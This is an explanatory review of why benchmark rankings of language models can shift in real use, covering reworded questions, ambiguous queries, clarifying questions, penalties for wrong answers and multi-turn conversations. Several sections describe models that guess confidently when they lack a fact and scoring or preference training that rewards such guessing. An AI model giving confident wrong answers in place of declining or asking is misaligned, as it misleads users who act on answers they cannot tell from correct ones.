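ChatBench can't show how often that happens, because it compares only two models, and their single-turn accuracy was far apart. The first pilot, with 100 participants, also included GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The researchers found no significant difference in users' accuracy between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and dropped the smaller model to collect more answers for each remaining one. Comparing models that were closer to each other would have been a better test of whether the order can change, though it would have needed many more participants.

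The participants were also answering questions that someone else had chosen. Every necessary fact was on their screen, though they could leave some out when they asked the model. People with their own questions may understand the background better and care more about the answer, but they often don't know which facts matter. ChatBench could therefore overstate or understate how much accuracy falls in ordinary use.

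### Whether rewording costs some models more

Running a study like ChatBench on twenty models would take thousands of participants. It is cheaper to have a language model play the user, as Chang and colleagues also did after training one on the conversations they collected. Researchers can also skip the conversation and have a language model reword benchmark questions, keeping only versions that still have the same answer. Most of the evidence on larger groups of models comes from such rewording. It isolates the effect of wording, but the model's wording may differ from how people write.

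The ranking of models usually changes little in these tests. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrased questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), Truong, Fogliato and colleagues had language models rewrite questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people, who differed in traits such as education, age, native language and interests. Average scores differed by 20 points between the most and least favourable styles on CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, and by 11 points on a test of common sense. Some of the ten models were much more sensitive to style than others, but the ranking shifted only slightly.

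Truong and colleagues had deliberately chosen models of very different ability, and they expected rankings of more closely matched models to be less stable. In a simulation with a public leaderboard for code generation, they found that a model could move by as many as 19 places, depending on the mix of writing styles. That figure is probably too high, because the simulation changed one model's score and kept its competitors' scores fixed, while styles that hurt one model tended to hurt the others too. On CoQA, the correlation between models' scores across styles was 0.84.

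Strong models have more to lose from rewording than weak ones. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Thakur, An and colleagues tested eight fairly small open models on 1,500 mathematics and general knowledge problems, with about 20 rewordings of each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93% in their original wording. It solved only 38% in all their wordings, and 99% in at least one. Across the three benchmarks, models that scored above 60% on the original wording always lost more problems than they gained, while weaker models sometimes gained more.

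Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that already solves 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93. This may also help explain why GPT-4o lost accuracy with users while Llama-3.1-8B mostly did not. The effect tends to bring models' scores closer together without changing their order.

On MMLU, the same study did find some changes in rank. When models were ranked by the share of questions they got right in every wording, the top three kept their places, but Llama-3.1-8B rose from sixth to fourth and Granite-3.3-8B fell from fifth to seventh. The rank correlation with the original order is still 0.88, partly because largely the same kinds of rewording did the most damage across models. Being right in all of about 20 wordings is a much stricter standard than any single user applies, and no humans checked the rewordings or the marking.

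### One wording or several

Which model copes better with rewording can depend on how many attempts the user makes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, estimated A for each question, the chance that a model answers correctly when someone picks one of its wordings at random. The average of A over all questions is the accuracy that users who each ask once should expect. The researchers then calculated two other scores for five different wordings:

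- Access@5, the average of 1 - (1 - A)^5, is the chance that at least one of the five gets a correct answer.
- Reliable@5, the average of A^5, is the chance that all five do.

Two models could both average 50% accuracy. One answers half of the questions correctly in any wording and always misses the other half. The other has an even chance of answering each question correctly every time the wording changes. Over five wordings, the first would score 50% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second would score 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

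Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks. Among 118 pairs of models whose average scores were within 2 points of each other, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of cases, but most of the differences were small. Each model led by more than 2 points on one of the measures in only 11 pairs, and both leads were statistically significant in 8 of those. The clearest case was on MMLU, where Llama-3 8B led Llama-3.1 8B by 10 points on Reliable@5 and trailed it by 9 on Access@5, although their averages were almost identical.

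Ranking all the models by ordinary accuracy gave a similar order to ranking them by the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares the order of every pair of models, was between 0.83 and 0.93, so roughly 4% to 9% of the pairs were in opposite orders. Among pairs within 3 points of each other on accuracy, the more accurate model was the less reliable one in 24%, and significantly so in about 10%.

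This evidence is stronger than most, because people checked a sample of the rewordings and agreed with the automatic filter about 97% of the time. On one benchmark, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the question was repeated in the same words, and 17.2% of the time when it was reworded.

Reliable@5 is probably more useful to users than Access@5, which counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right. A person who gets five different answers still has to work out which to believe. An organisation with many users who word their questions differently would want a model that gives all of them the right answer.

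### From paraphrases to real requests

Larger changes in ranking appear in tasks other than question answering. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested how well eleven models followed instructions. Rephrasing an instruction reversed the order of between 7% and 24% of model pairs. With one phrasing, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth.

*RealSWE* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks as short requests like those users write, instead of the benchmark's detailed descriptions. All seven solved fewer tasks, losing between 4 and 8 points, and their ranking changed. Four of the models had started within 1.7 points of one another, so small differences in their losses could change their order.

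Real requests, unlike paraphrases, often leave out facts. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) contrasts patients' questions with those in medical exams. Exam questions are long, technical and written to contain everything needed to reach one right answer. Patients ask short questions in everyday words and often omit details that a doctor would have to ask about, which may come out only over several messages. Rewording tests exclude such questions because they keep only versions that still lead to the original answer, so a model can rank highly on them without having to detect missing information.

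## Ambiguous questions and the choice to ask or guess

A model that receives an incomplete or ambiguous question can guess what the user meant, ask, or say that it doesn't know. Under a fixed answer key, only a guess can earn credit. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random scores 0.25 on average, while one that replies "I don't know" or asks what the question means scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines or asks, and developers who compete on such scores have a reason to train models to guess.

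For the user, a wrong guess is often the worst outcome. Someone who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, and someone who gets a clarifying question can answer it, but a wrong answer usually looks no different from a right one. Evaluators can allow for this by deducting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and declining earns 0, then a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

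p - w(1 - p)

Guessing raises the expected score only if p, the chance that the guess is right, is greater than w/(1 + w), where w is the penalty for a wrong answer. When w is 0, as in the ordinary test, guessing always raises the expected score. When w is 1, the guess must be more likely right than wrong, and when w is 9, it must have a better than 90% chance of being right. A penalty of 9 might suit questions about drug doses but would be far too high for film trivia.

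Penalties for wrong answers make it worthwhile for a model to say "I don't know", but they don't help a single-turn test score clarifying questions. The value of a clarifying question depends on the user's reply and on what the model does with it, and a single-turn test ends before the user replies.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Ambiguity is common in ordinary searches. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, from a benchmark that assumed each had a single answer. They paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer and to reword the question slightly so that it fitted only that answer. One person asked when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. The answer is 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November 2001 for the release in cinemas. Another asked how many sacks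 the American football player Clay Matthews had in his career. Two players have that name, one with 69.5 sacks and the other with 91.5.

More than half of the questions in the parts of the dataset meant for testing had several answers. This share may overstate how many searches need a clarifying question, because the workers were told to look for ambiguity, the test questions were harder than average, and most people who ask about a film's release probably want the cinema date. The share itself is also uncertain, because pairs of workers who annotated the same question agreed only moderately on its answers.

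Min and colleagues asked models to give every answer at once, because clarifying questions would make the user's search longer. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are valid) with recall R (the share of the valid answers that the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the Harry Potter question, a model that gives both dates has an F1 of 1. A model that guesses only the cinema date has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and it no longer gets full marks. A model that asks a clarifying question still scores 0.

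When a question could refer to either of two release dates, giving both seems better than asking which one the user means, since both fit in one sentence. This is less practical when a question has dozens of interpretations or each answer takes a page. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) therefore provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question that InstructGPT drafted and people corrected where necessary. A model has to detect the ambiguity, write a clarifying question and use the reply to answer the original question.

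Detecting ambiguity can take knowledge. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions whose wording shows that they are ambiguous, such as "Who won?", from those that look clear to anyone who doesn't know the subject. Any competent model can respond to the first kind with a general request for more detail. But a model needs to know that a film's premiere and cinema release had different dates to ask which one the user means. More knowledgeable models should therefore have some advantage at asking too, which makes them less likely to lose their lead when users can reply.

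### When asking beats guessing

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A can answer 90% of questions correctly, whichever reading the user intends, but it never asks for clarification. When a question is ambiguous, it guesses that the user meant the more common reading, and is right 60% of the time. Model B can answer only 80% of questions correctly, but it asks for clarification whenever a question is ambiguous. Users reply 90% of the time, and when they don't, Model B guesses the same way Model A does.

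On ambiguous questions, A is right 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. B is right 80% of the time if the user replies and 48% if not, which averages 76.8%. If a share s of all questions is ambiguous, the two models score

A: 0.9(1 - s) + 0.54s = 0.9 - 0.36s

B: 0.8(1 - s) + 0.768s = 0.8 - 0.032s

B overtakes A when 0.328s is greater than 0.1, which means s must exceed about 0.30. If a script marks B's clarifying questions as errors, B's score drops to 0.8(1 - s), as the table also shows.

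| Share of ambiguous questions | A (%) | B with users (%) | B, clarifying questions marked wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 86.4 | 79.7 | 72.0 |
| 30% | 79.2 | 79.0 | 56.0 |
| 50% | 72.0 | 78.4 | 40.0 |

When half of the questions are ambiguous, B leads by 6 points with users but trails by 32 in the single-turn test. B can never lead in that test, and it falls further behind as the share of ambiguous questions grows. The test favors A even more if the answer key lists only the more common reading, because A always guesses that reading and so scores 90% however many questions are ambiguous.

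Clarifying questions also take up the user's time. Suppose each one costs c, measured in accuracy, so that c = 0.05 means that a user would put up with one extra turn for a 5-point better chance of a correct answer. B's score becomes 0.8 - 0.032s - cs, and B leads only if

s > 0.1 / (0.328 - c)

B leads only if more than 36% of questions are ambiguous at c = 0.05, or more than 44% at c = 0.10. Above about c = 0.23, B can't lead even if every question is ambiguous. Someone looking up a film date on a phone might well set c that high, while a patient describing chest pain would probably set it close to zero. The two models could therefore rank differently for two groups of users even if the same share of each group's questions is ambiguous.

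B should not ask every time, either. Suppose a model has the correct answer to a share k of questions, the more common reading is right with probability p, and users reply with probability q. Asking then raises its accuracy on an ambiguous question by kq(1 - p). For B, the gain is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 29 points, well above any penalty for asking considered so far. If the more common reading were right 95% of the time, the gain would be under 4 points, and B would do better to guess with a penalty of c = 0.05.

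The example assumes that B recognises every ambiguous question, never asks about a clear one and always uses the reply correctly. If A could do the same, it would score 0.9 - 0.036s and beat B at every s. The reversal comes entirely from B asking about ambiguous questions when A does not. Researchers have tried instructing real models to ask, but this has often made them worse, so a developer may not be able to remove the reversal by adding a line to A's instructions.

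### Tests that withhold facts

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns written medical exam cases into conversations. The tested model plays the doctor and starts with the multiple-choice question and only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second language model plays the patient, has the full record and answers each question with at most two facts from it. In one case, the tested model is told that a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, little appetite and little energy, and it must choose between four drugs. It has to ask to learn that she also feels increasingly hopeless and now drinks a glass of wine every night instead of eating dinner.

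The models never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned that option. Even then, they answered most cases immediately, and their accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered from the same opening facts with no chance to ask. An analysis of GPT-3.5's conversations found that it asked for facts that weren't in the record and often repeated questions the patient had been unable to answer. Removing either kind of exchange raised accuracy by about 2 points. Removing repeated questions and rewriting the rest as an ordinary paragraph raised it by 5.7 points, to above its level when the model asked nothing. GPT-3.5 had collected useful facts but used them less well when they were presented as a dialogue.

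Two of the models tied on 140 dermatology cases when they had the full record. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| What the model had | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Question and options only | 52.9 | 29.3 |
| Opening facts, no asking | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| Opening facts, could ask | 62.1 | 45.0 |
| Opening facts, could ask, with confidence check | 72.1 | 59.3 |

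The first row shows no difference between GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, but Llama-3-70B led by 17 points when the models had to find the facts themselves. Better questions can't explain all of that lead, because Llama-3-70B was already 7 points ahead when neither model could ask any. This may be because it was better at guessing from the options, which it did far better than chance even without any information about the patient. The other 10 points came when the models could ask questions, as GPT-3.5's score fell and Llama-3-70B's hardly changed. With 140 cases, each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 17-point lead is probably real, but the split between guessing and asking is much less certain.

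On a larger set of 1,273 general medical cases, Llama-3-70B led by 29 points with the full record and by 13 when both models started with little information and could ask questions. The interactive setting separated the two tied models on the smaller set and narrowed Llama-3-70B's lead on the larger one, but it did not reverse their order on either.

The "confidence check" in the last row is a separate step before each turn. The model gives a reason and rates its confidence on a five-level scale, repeats this twice, and asks another question if the average rating is too low. The check added 10 points for Llama-3-70B and 14 for GPT-3.5. With it, GPT-3.5 scored nearly as high as Llama-3-70B did without it, although in general the check closed only about half of the gap between answering from the opening facts and answering from the full record. Model rankings on such a test therefore depend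 partly on the software around the models, and a product built on the weaker model could be the better one if its vendor uses different software.

These scores still combine skill at asking with skill at diagnosis. *ALFA* (2025) separates the two. It uses MediQ's patients, but has the same small Llama model decide when to stop asking and make the diagnosis. Only the model that writes the questions changes, so any difference in accuracy must come from the questions.

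The dermatology cases came from the Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine (CRAFT-MD), which Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, CRAFT-MD tests whether a model can lead a clinical conversation, take a complete history and reach the right diagnosis. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery board exam questions and also found that accuracy fell when a conversation replaced the written case. This result supports the finding that models lose accuracy when they must collect facts, but not the claim that their ranking changes.

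### Solving a problem and knowing what is missing

A medical case can have many useful questions, which makes it hard to say whether a model asked the right one. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using problems that each lack exactly one fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to say how many she has now. If she started with x eggs, the answer is x - 1, which can't be worked out without knowing x. This problem is underspecified but not ambiguous, because everyone reads it the same way. The model picks a question from a list and scores a point if the reply would make the problem solvable.

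The benchmark covers school mathematics, logic and planning. In the planning problems, the model must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing where all of them are. For example, it may need to ask whether block D is on block B, because D would then have to move first. The model chooses from an average of 46 options, including "no questions needed".

Li, Kim and Wang also restored the missing facts and asked the models to solve the completed problems, so each model's skill at solving problems can be compared directly with its skill at picking the right question. When told to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 70% of the completed planning problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 53%. But Gemini picked the right question 46% of the time and Claude only 34%. With 7,500 planning problems, this reversal in ranking is too large to be explained by chance.

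This result may be due to the prompt, though. When the prompt included four worked examples, Claude beat Gemini both at solving the problems (55% against 48%) and at picking the right question to ask (35% against 19%). With neither examples nor an instruction to reason, each model could solve 57% to 58% of the problems once the missing information was filled in, yet Gemini picked the right question 47% of the time and Claude 8%. QuestBench therefore shows that the better solver can be the worse asker, but not that either model is the better asker in general. In practice, which model asks better would depend on the instructions a company gives it.

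Across models and problems, solving completed problems and picking the right question for incomplete ones were only weakly related, with rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.40. In logic, Gemini solved 89% of the completed problems when it reasoned step by step, but picked the right question in only 35% of the incomplete ones. On school mathematics, by contrast, the best models picked the right question more than 90% of the time.

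Another experiment mixed complete and incomplete planning problems and let the models answer "not sure". About 42% of the problems lacked a necessary fact, but without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o answered "not sure" in only 1% to 5% of cases. A model that fails to detect a missing fact will not ask for it, even if it is good at choosing questions from a list.

These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer systems can do far better when they have to collect facts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company's system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by questioning the patient and ordering tests. The system runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the cost of each test. Park (2026) reports the results in *Better than doctors*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24.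 On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks, because specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases. But it shows that current systems can reach a diagnosis by asking questions, which the 2024 models mostly failed to do. Microsoft ran the system with models from several companies and got the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Microsoft says its AI surpasses doctors' diagnoses in complex cases* (Sizov, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel added to it. The scores don't show whether the models would have ranked differently if given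 the complete cases at the start.

### Why training discourages questions

Developers usually train chat models on people's preferences between replies. A rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one, and the training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Suppose one reply to the Harry Potter question gives the cinema date and the other asks whether the user means the premiere or the cinema release. A rater who has the cinema release in mind sees one correct answer and one reply that doesn't answer the question. If 60% of raters think of the cinema release and all of them choose the direct answer, raters prefer the guess in most comparisons and the model learns to guess.

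Zhang and colleagues address this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) by basing the preference on two turns instead of one. In the Harry Potter example, the clarifying question should now be preferred because it would lead to the right date for both groups of users, while the guess would satisfy only the first. If hardly anyone meant the second reading, asking would help little, so the same method can also teach a model when not to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that training on these preferences produced better question-answering results than training on standard single-turn preferences, though their evaluation used language models to simulate the users.

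*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the same principle to longer conversations by rewarding a reply for what it contributes to later turns. Both methods depend on how well the simulated user matches a real one. If the simulated user answers every question promptly, asking appears to have no downside. In the example with models A and B, this would be like training B as though q were 1 and c were 0, then releasing it to people who sometimes close the window instead of replying.

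### Needless questions

Many people find clarifying questions annoying, particularly when the answer was obvious, and their objection is partly right. Suppose model B also asks for clarification on 20% of clear questions, and each request reduces the value to the user by 0.05. B then overtakes A only when 38% of questions are ambiguous, compared with 36% if it asks only when necessary. If the 10% of users who don't reply also leave without an answer, whether or not the request was needed, the threshold rises to 49%.

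Needless questions can also lower accuracy. In MediQ, asking more questions helped when questioning stopped based on the model's own confidence. But when Li, Balachandran and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, accuracy fell once that number was too high. They suggest that the later questions tended to be irrelevant or repetitive.

There is much less evidence on how annoyed users get. In Lee and colleagues' 2022 quiz, people sent more queries to TextBabbage than to Jumbo but found TextBabbage easier to use, so extra turns don't always make a model feel harder to use. However, those people chose to send another message, and they may have felt differently if the model had required one. *CollabLLM* includes instructions for an assistant to always ask when a request is unclear, while limiting how much users have to read and type. A test with real users could measure whether a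 model manages both, which a fixed list of questions could not.

Users also dislike it when a model guesses wrongly what they want. In the November 2026 review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, and that most of the feedback on it was negative. This is one commentator's summary, and the complaints cover more than unclear requests, but it suggests that a model can score near the top of benchmarks and still disappoint people because it misjudges what they are asking for.

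### Guessing when the model does not know

A user can clear up an ambiguous question but usually can't supply a fact that the model never learned. When a model lacks the fact, it has to guess or decline, and current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 30 questions wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 75%.

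In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain some of the differences but hardly a gap between 59% and 4%.

Ranking the models by accuracy alone hides this. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. To see how much guessing could matter, suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest. (The accuracies are invented.) Out of 100 questions, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives 2. If a correct answer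 earns one point and a wrong answer loses half a point, the less accurate model scores slightly higher, 49 to about 48.

A model that declines every question has an error rate of zero, so a low rate isn't always a good sign. The rate also leaves out how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. Someone who can easily check an answer may prefer a model that guesses, because even an uncertain suggestion gives them somewhere to start, but someone who will act on the answer without checking it is probably better off with a model that declines.

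## When the facts arrive over several turns

A clarifying question helps only if the model can combine the user's reply with what came before, which GPT-3.5 did poorly in MediQ. A single-turn test can't detect this weakness, because the model gets every fact in one message.

### Tests that supply a correct history

Researchers met the problem before chatbots were common. In conversational question answering, a person asks a series of questions about a text, and later questions often depend on earlier answers. To test models cheaply, evaluators recorded conversations between two people and put the questions to each model in order. With each question, the model also received the earlier questions and their correct answers, known as the gold history, regardless of what it had answered. A model that got the first question wrong therefore received the correct answer along with the second question.

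Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, compared this method with live conversations. Crowd workers asked four models 15,059 questions about 100 passages that they couldn't see, and afterwards judged the answers against the passages. The automatic tests measured how many words a model's answer shared with the correct one (F1), so only the order of the models is comparable between rows:

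| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Model's own earlier answers (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Live conversations (% correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

GraphFlow beat BERT, the simplest of the four models, when it had the gold history, but came last in the other two tests. Its ranking dropped because it got worse at identifying questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the correct response is to say so. GraphFlow identified 59% of these questions with the gold history and 33% with its own earlier answers, while BERT's rate fell from 68% to 61%. On questions that did have an answer, GraphFlow stayed ahead of BERT in every test.

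The live result is weaker evidence because people asked the two models different questions. Of the questions they asked BERT, 35% had no answer in the passage, compared with 21% for GraphFlow. BERT handled 95% of these correctly and GraphFlow 73%, so the mix of questions favoured BERT. If both models had been given GraphFlow's mix, GraphFlow would have scored about a point higher than BERT. As in Li's email example, the models' replies changed what people asked next.

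Putting a model's own answers into the history makes some recorded questions meaningless. One asks whether the preacher Billy Graham retired "after his mumps diagnosis", which is confusing if the model's previous answer never mentioned mumps. Li and colleagues found that 23% of the questions they checked became invalid this way. When the affected questions were rewritten automatically, the four models ranked in the same order as in the live conversations. *Interview Evaluation* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2023) avoids recorded questions altogether by having ChatGPT ask new ones in response to the model's answers.

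### Splitting a question into pieces

In those conversations, each question asked for a separate answer. Chatbot users also spread a single question over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting benchmark tasks into "shards", each with one piece of information. One task is about Jay, who can build 20 snowballs an hour, though 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to get 60. It becomes five shards:

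1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

With all of this in one message, a model can work out that 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of 12, so Jay needs 5 hours. If the melting comes up last, the model may already have answered 3 hours and will then have to abandon that answer.

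Laban and Hayashi compared three main conditions. In the full condition, the model got the original task in one message. In the concatenated condition, it got all the shards at once as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, in its own words. This conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the shards ran out, so the model could make several attempts, whereas the other two conditions allowed only one.

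The study covered 15 models and 600 tasks, which included school mathematics, programming, database queries, calls to other software, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Ten runs of each task in each condition produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, scores were 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full one, but only 5% lower in the concatenated one. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several turns rather than from the new wording. Each model's average loss was between 34% (Llama 4 Scout) and about 50% (OLMo-2-13B).

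Revealing one fact per turn is artificial, since few people would send a separate message just to say that Jay's opponent is his sister. But when Laban and Hayashi split 31 tasks into anywhere from two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy even with two. They suspect that real conversations go worse than their simulations, because real users may never supply all the facts. However, a real user can object to a wrong assumption, while the simulated user mostly just supplied the next fact. The drop in ordinary use could therefore be larger or smaller than in the simulations.

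The drop also depends on the task. When Laban and Hayashi revealed a German document two sentences at a time and asked for a translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence barely changes the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Which models lost the most

Of the six kinds of task, mathematics is the closest to ordinary question answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the rank among all 15 models for nine of them:

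| Model | Full | Rank | Sharded | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.3 | 1 | 67.0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 2 | 67.3 | 4 |
| Command A | 94.5 | 3 | 66.0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.8 | 4 | 67.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7 | 5= | 70.7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7 | 5= | 61.5 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 11 | 70.0 | 2 |
| o3 | 81.6 | 12 | 63.1 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 15 | 37.4 | 15 |

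Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two conditions is 0.68, and it rises to 0.83 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The top seven sharded scores are within 5 points of each other, and each is based on only about 100 problems, so their exact order means little. Claude's improvement relative to Llama 4 Scout is harder to attribute to chance, since Claude lost 15 points and Scout lost 29.

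Some of the full scores look odd, though. OpenAI built o3 for reasoning, yet it scored below GPT-4o-mini's 88% on complete school mathematics problems. Something other than mathematical skill, such as how the software extracted the final answer, may have lowered the full scores of o3 and Claude. It would have lowered their sharded scores less, because a model could try again in that condition. Part of the change in ranking could therefore come from the test itself.

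The largest reversals were in tasks that required calls to other software. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 98% of these calls correctly in the full condition, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 83%. In the sharded condition, Gemini fell to 36% and Llama to 46%, so the much stronger model fell behind. These tasks are not question answering, but they show that a large lead on complete instructions can disappear when the same instructions arrive in pieces.

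### Aptitude and unreliability

As with reworded questions, models with the same average score can differ in how consistent they are. To separate ability from consistency, Laban and Hayashi ran each task N = 10 times, which gave scores S₁ to S₁₀ between 0 and 100, and calculated three measures:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

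Aptitude is how well a model does when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task. Laban and Hayashi averaged each measure over the tasks. Between the full and sharded conditions, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the sharded condition, the gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points. They conclude that the models could mostly still solve the tasks but became much less consistent.

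That conclusion depends partly on the choice of percentiles. Four of the six kinds of task score each answer as either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong). With ten runs and the usual method of calculating percentiles, any task that a model solves between two and eight times has an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. If a model goes from solving a task every time to solving it three times in ten, its aptitude stays at 100 while its average falls by 70 points. The average should matter more to someone who has only one conversation about a problem.

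In the full condition, models with higher aptitude tended to be more reliable, but in the sharded condition, all 15 models had similarly high unreliability. A buyer therefore could not assume that the model with the best benchmark score would also be the most reliable in conversation.

Reducing the randomness of a model's output by lowering its temperature setting did not solve this. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 18 to 3 in the full condition but only from 41 to 32 in the sharded one. It was still 30 when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation, so a little randomness has a much larger effect over several turns.

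### Why the final answer goes wrong

Laban and Hayashi identify four likely causes:

- Models answer too early. In the mathematics and programming tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the first fifth of the turns had an average score of 31. When the first attempt came in the last fifth, the average was 64.
- They build on their earlier wrong answers. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in the sharded condition than in the full one, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.
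- They neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from the second and third turns.
- They write too much. Long replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later treat as facts from the user. In programming, the average score was 55 in conversations with the shortest replies and 43 in those with the longest.

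The evidence on reply length is fairly good because it compares runs of the same model on the same task. The evidence on early answers is weaker, since the tasks on which models answer early may differ from the others. Still, it is plausible that answering early hurts performance. If so, models that ask or wait have an advantage that a single-turn test would miss.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that a model's earlier replies hurt its later answers. After a sharded conversation, the simulated user restated every fact in one message, and the model got one more try. GPT-4o scored 77% on four kinds of task, compared with 59% without the reminder. But it scored 91% when it got the same list of facts at the start of a new conversation. Since the facts were the same, the gap must come from the conversation that preceded the list. Repeating the known facts at every turn, which a chatbot's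 software could do automatically, raised GPT-4o's score only to 65%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong will often do better to start a new one with all the facts in the first message.

### Whether the drop has shrunk

Several studies from 2026 have tested newer models. In *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), ten models replied to requests at the end of conversations with up to eight user turns. A language model compared each reply with GPT-4's reply to the same request without the earlier conversation. Ranking the models by how often they won gives almost the same order as the single-turn version of the test, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Only two pairs of models swapped places, and the models in each pair had been within 2 points of each other.

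However, each request in this test contained all the necessary information. GPT-4 had also written all the earlier replies so, as with gold history, the models did not have to deal with their own mistakes. The result suggests that a longer conversation alone barely changes how models rank. The larger changes in ranking seem to require facts that depend on one another, or mistakes that stay in the conversation.

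Two other studies spread the facts of a task over several turns. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, wrote the user's messages by script and held back some of the facts for two later turns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, reused 414 of Laban and Hayashi's tasks and had a simulated user reveal one shard at a time. The table compares OpenAI models from the three studies, in percent correct:

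| Study and task | Model | Complete task | Facts spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi, mathematics | GPT-4.1 | 92 | 71 |
| Tack and colleagues, mathematics | GPT-5.5 | 99 | 96 |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 | 77 |
| Laban and Hayashi, programming | GPT-4.1 | 97 | 73 |
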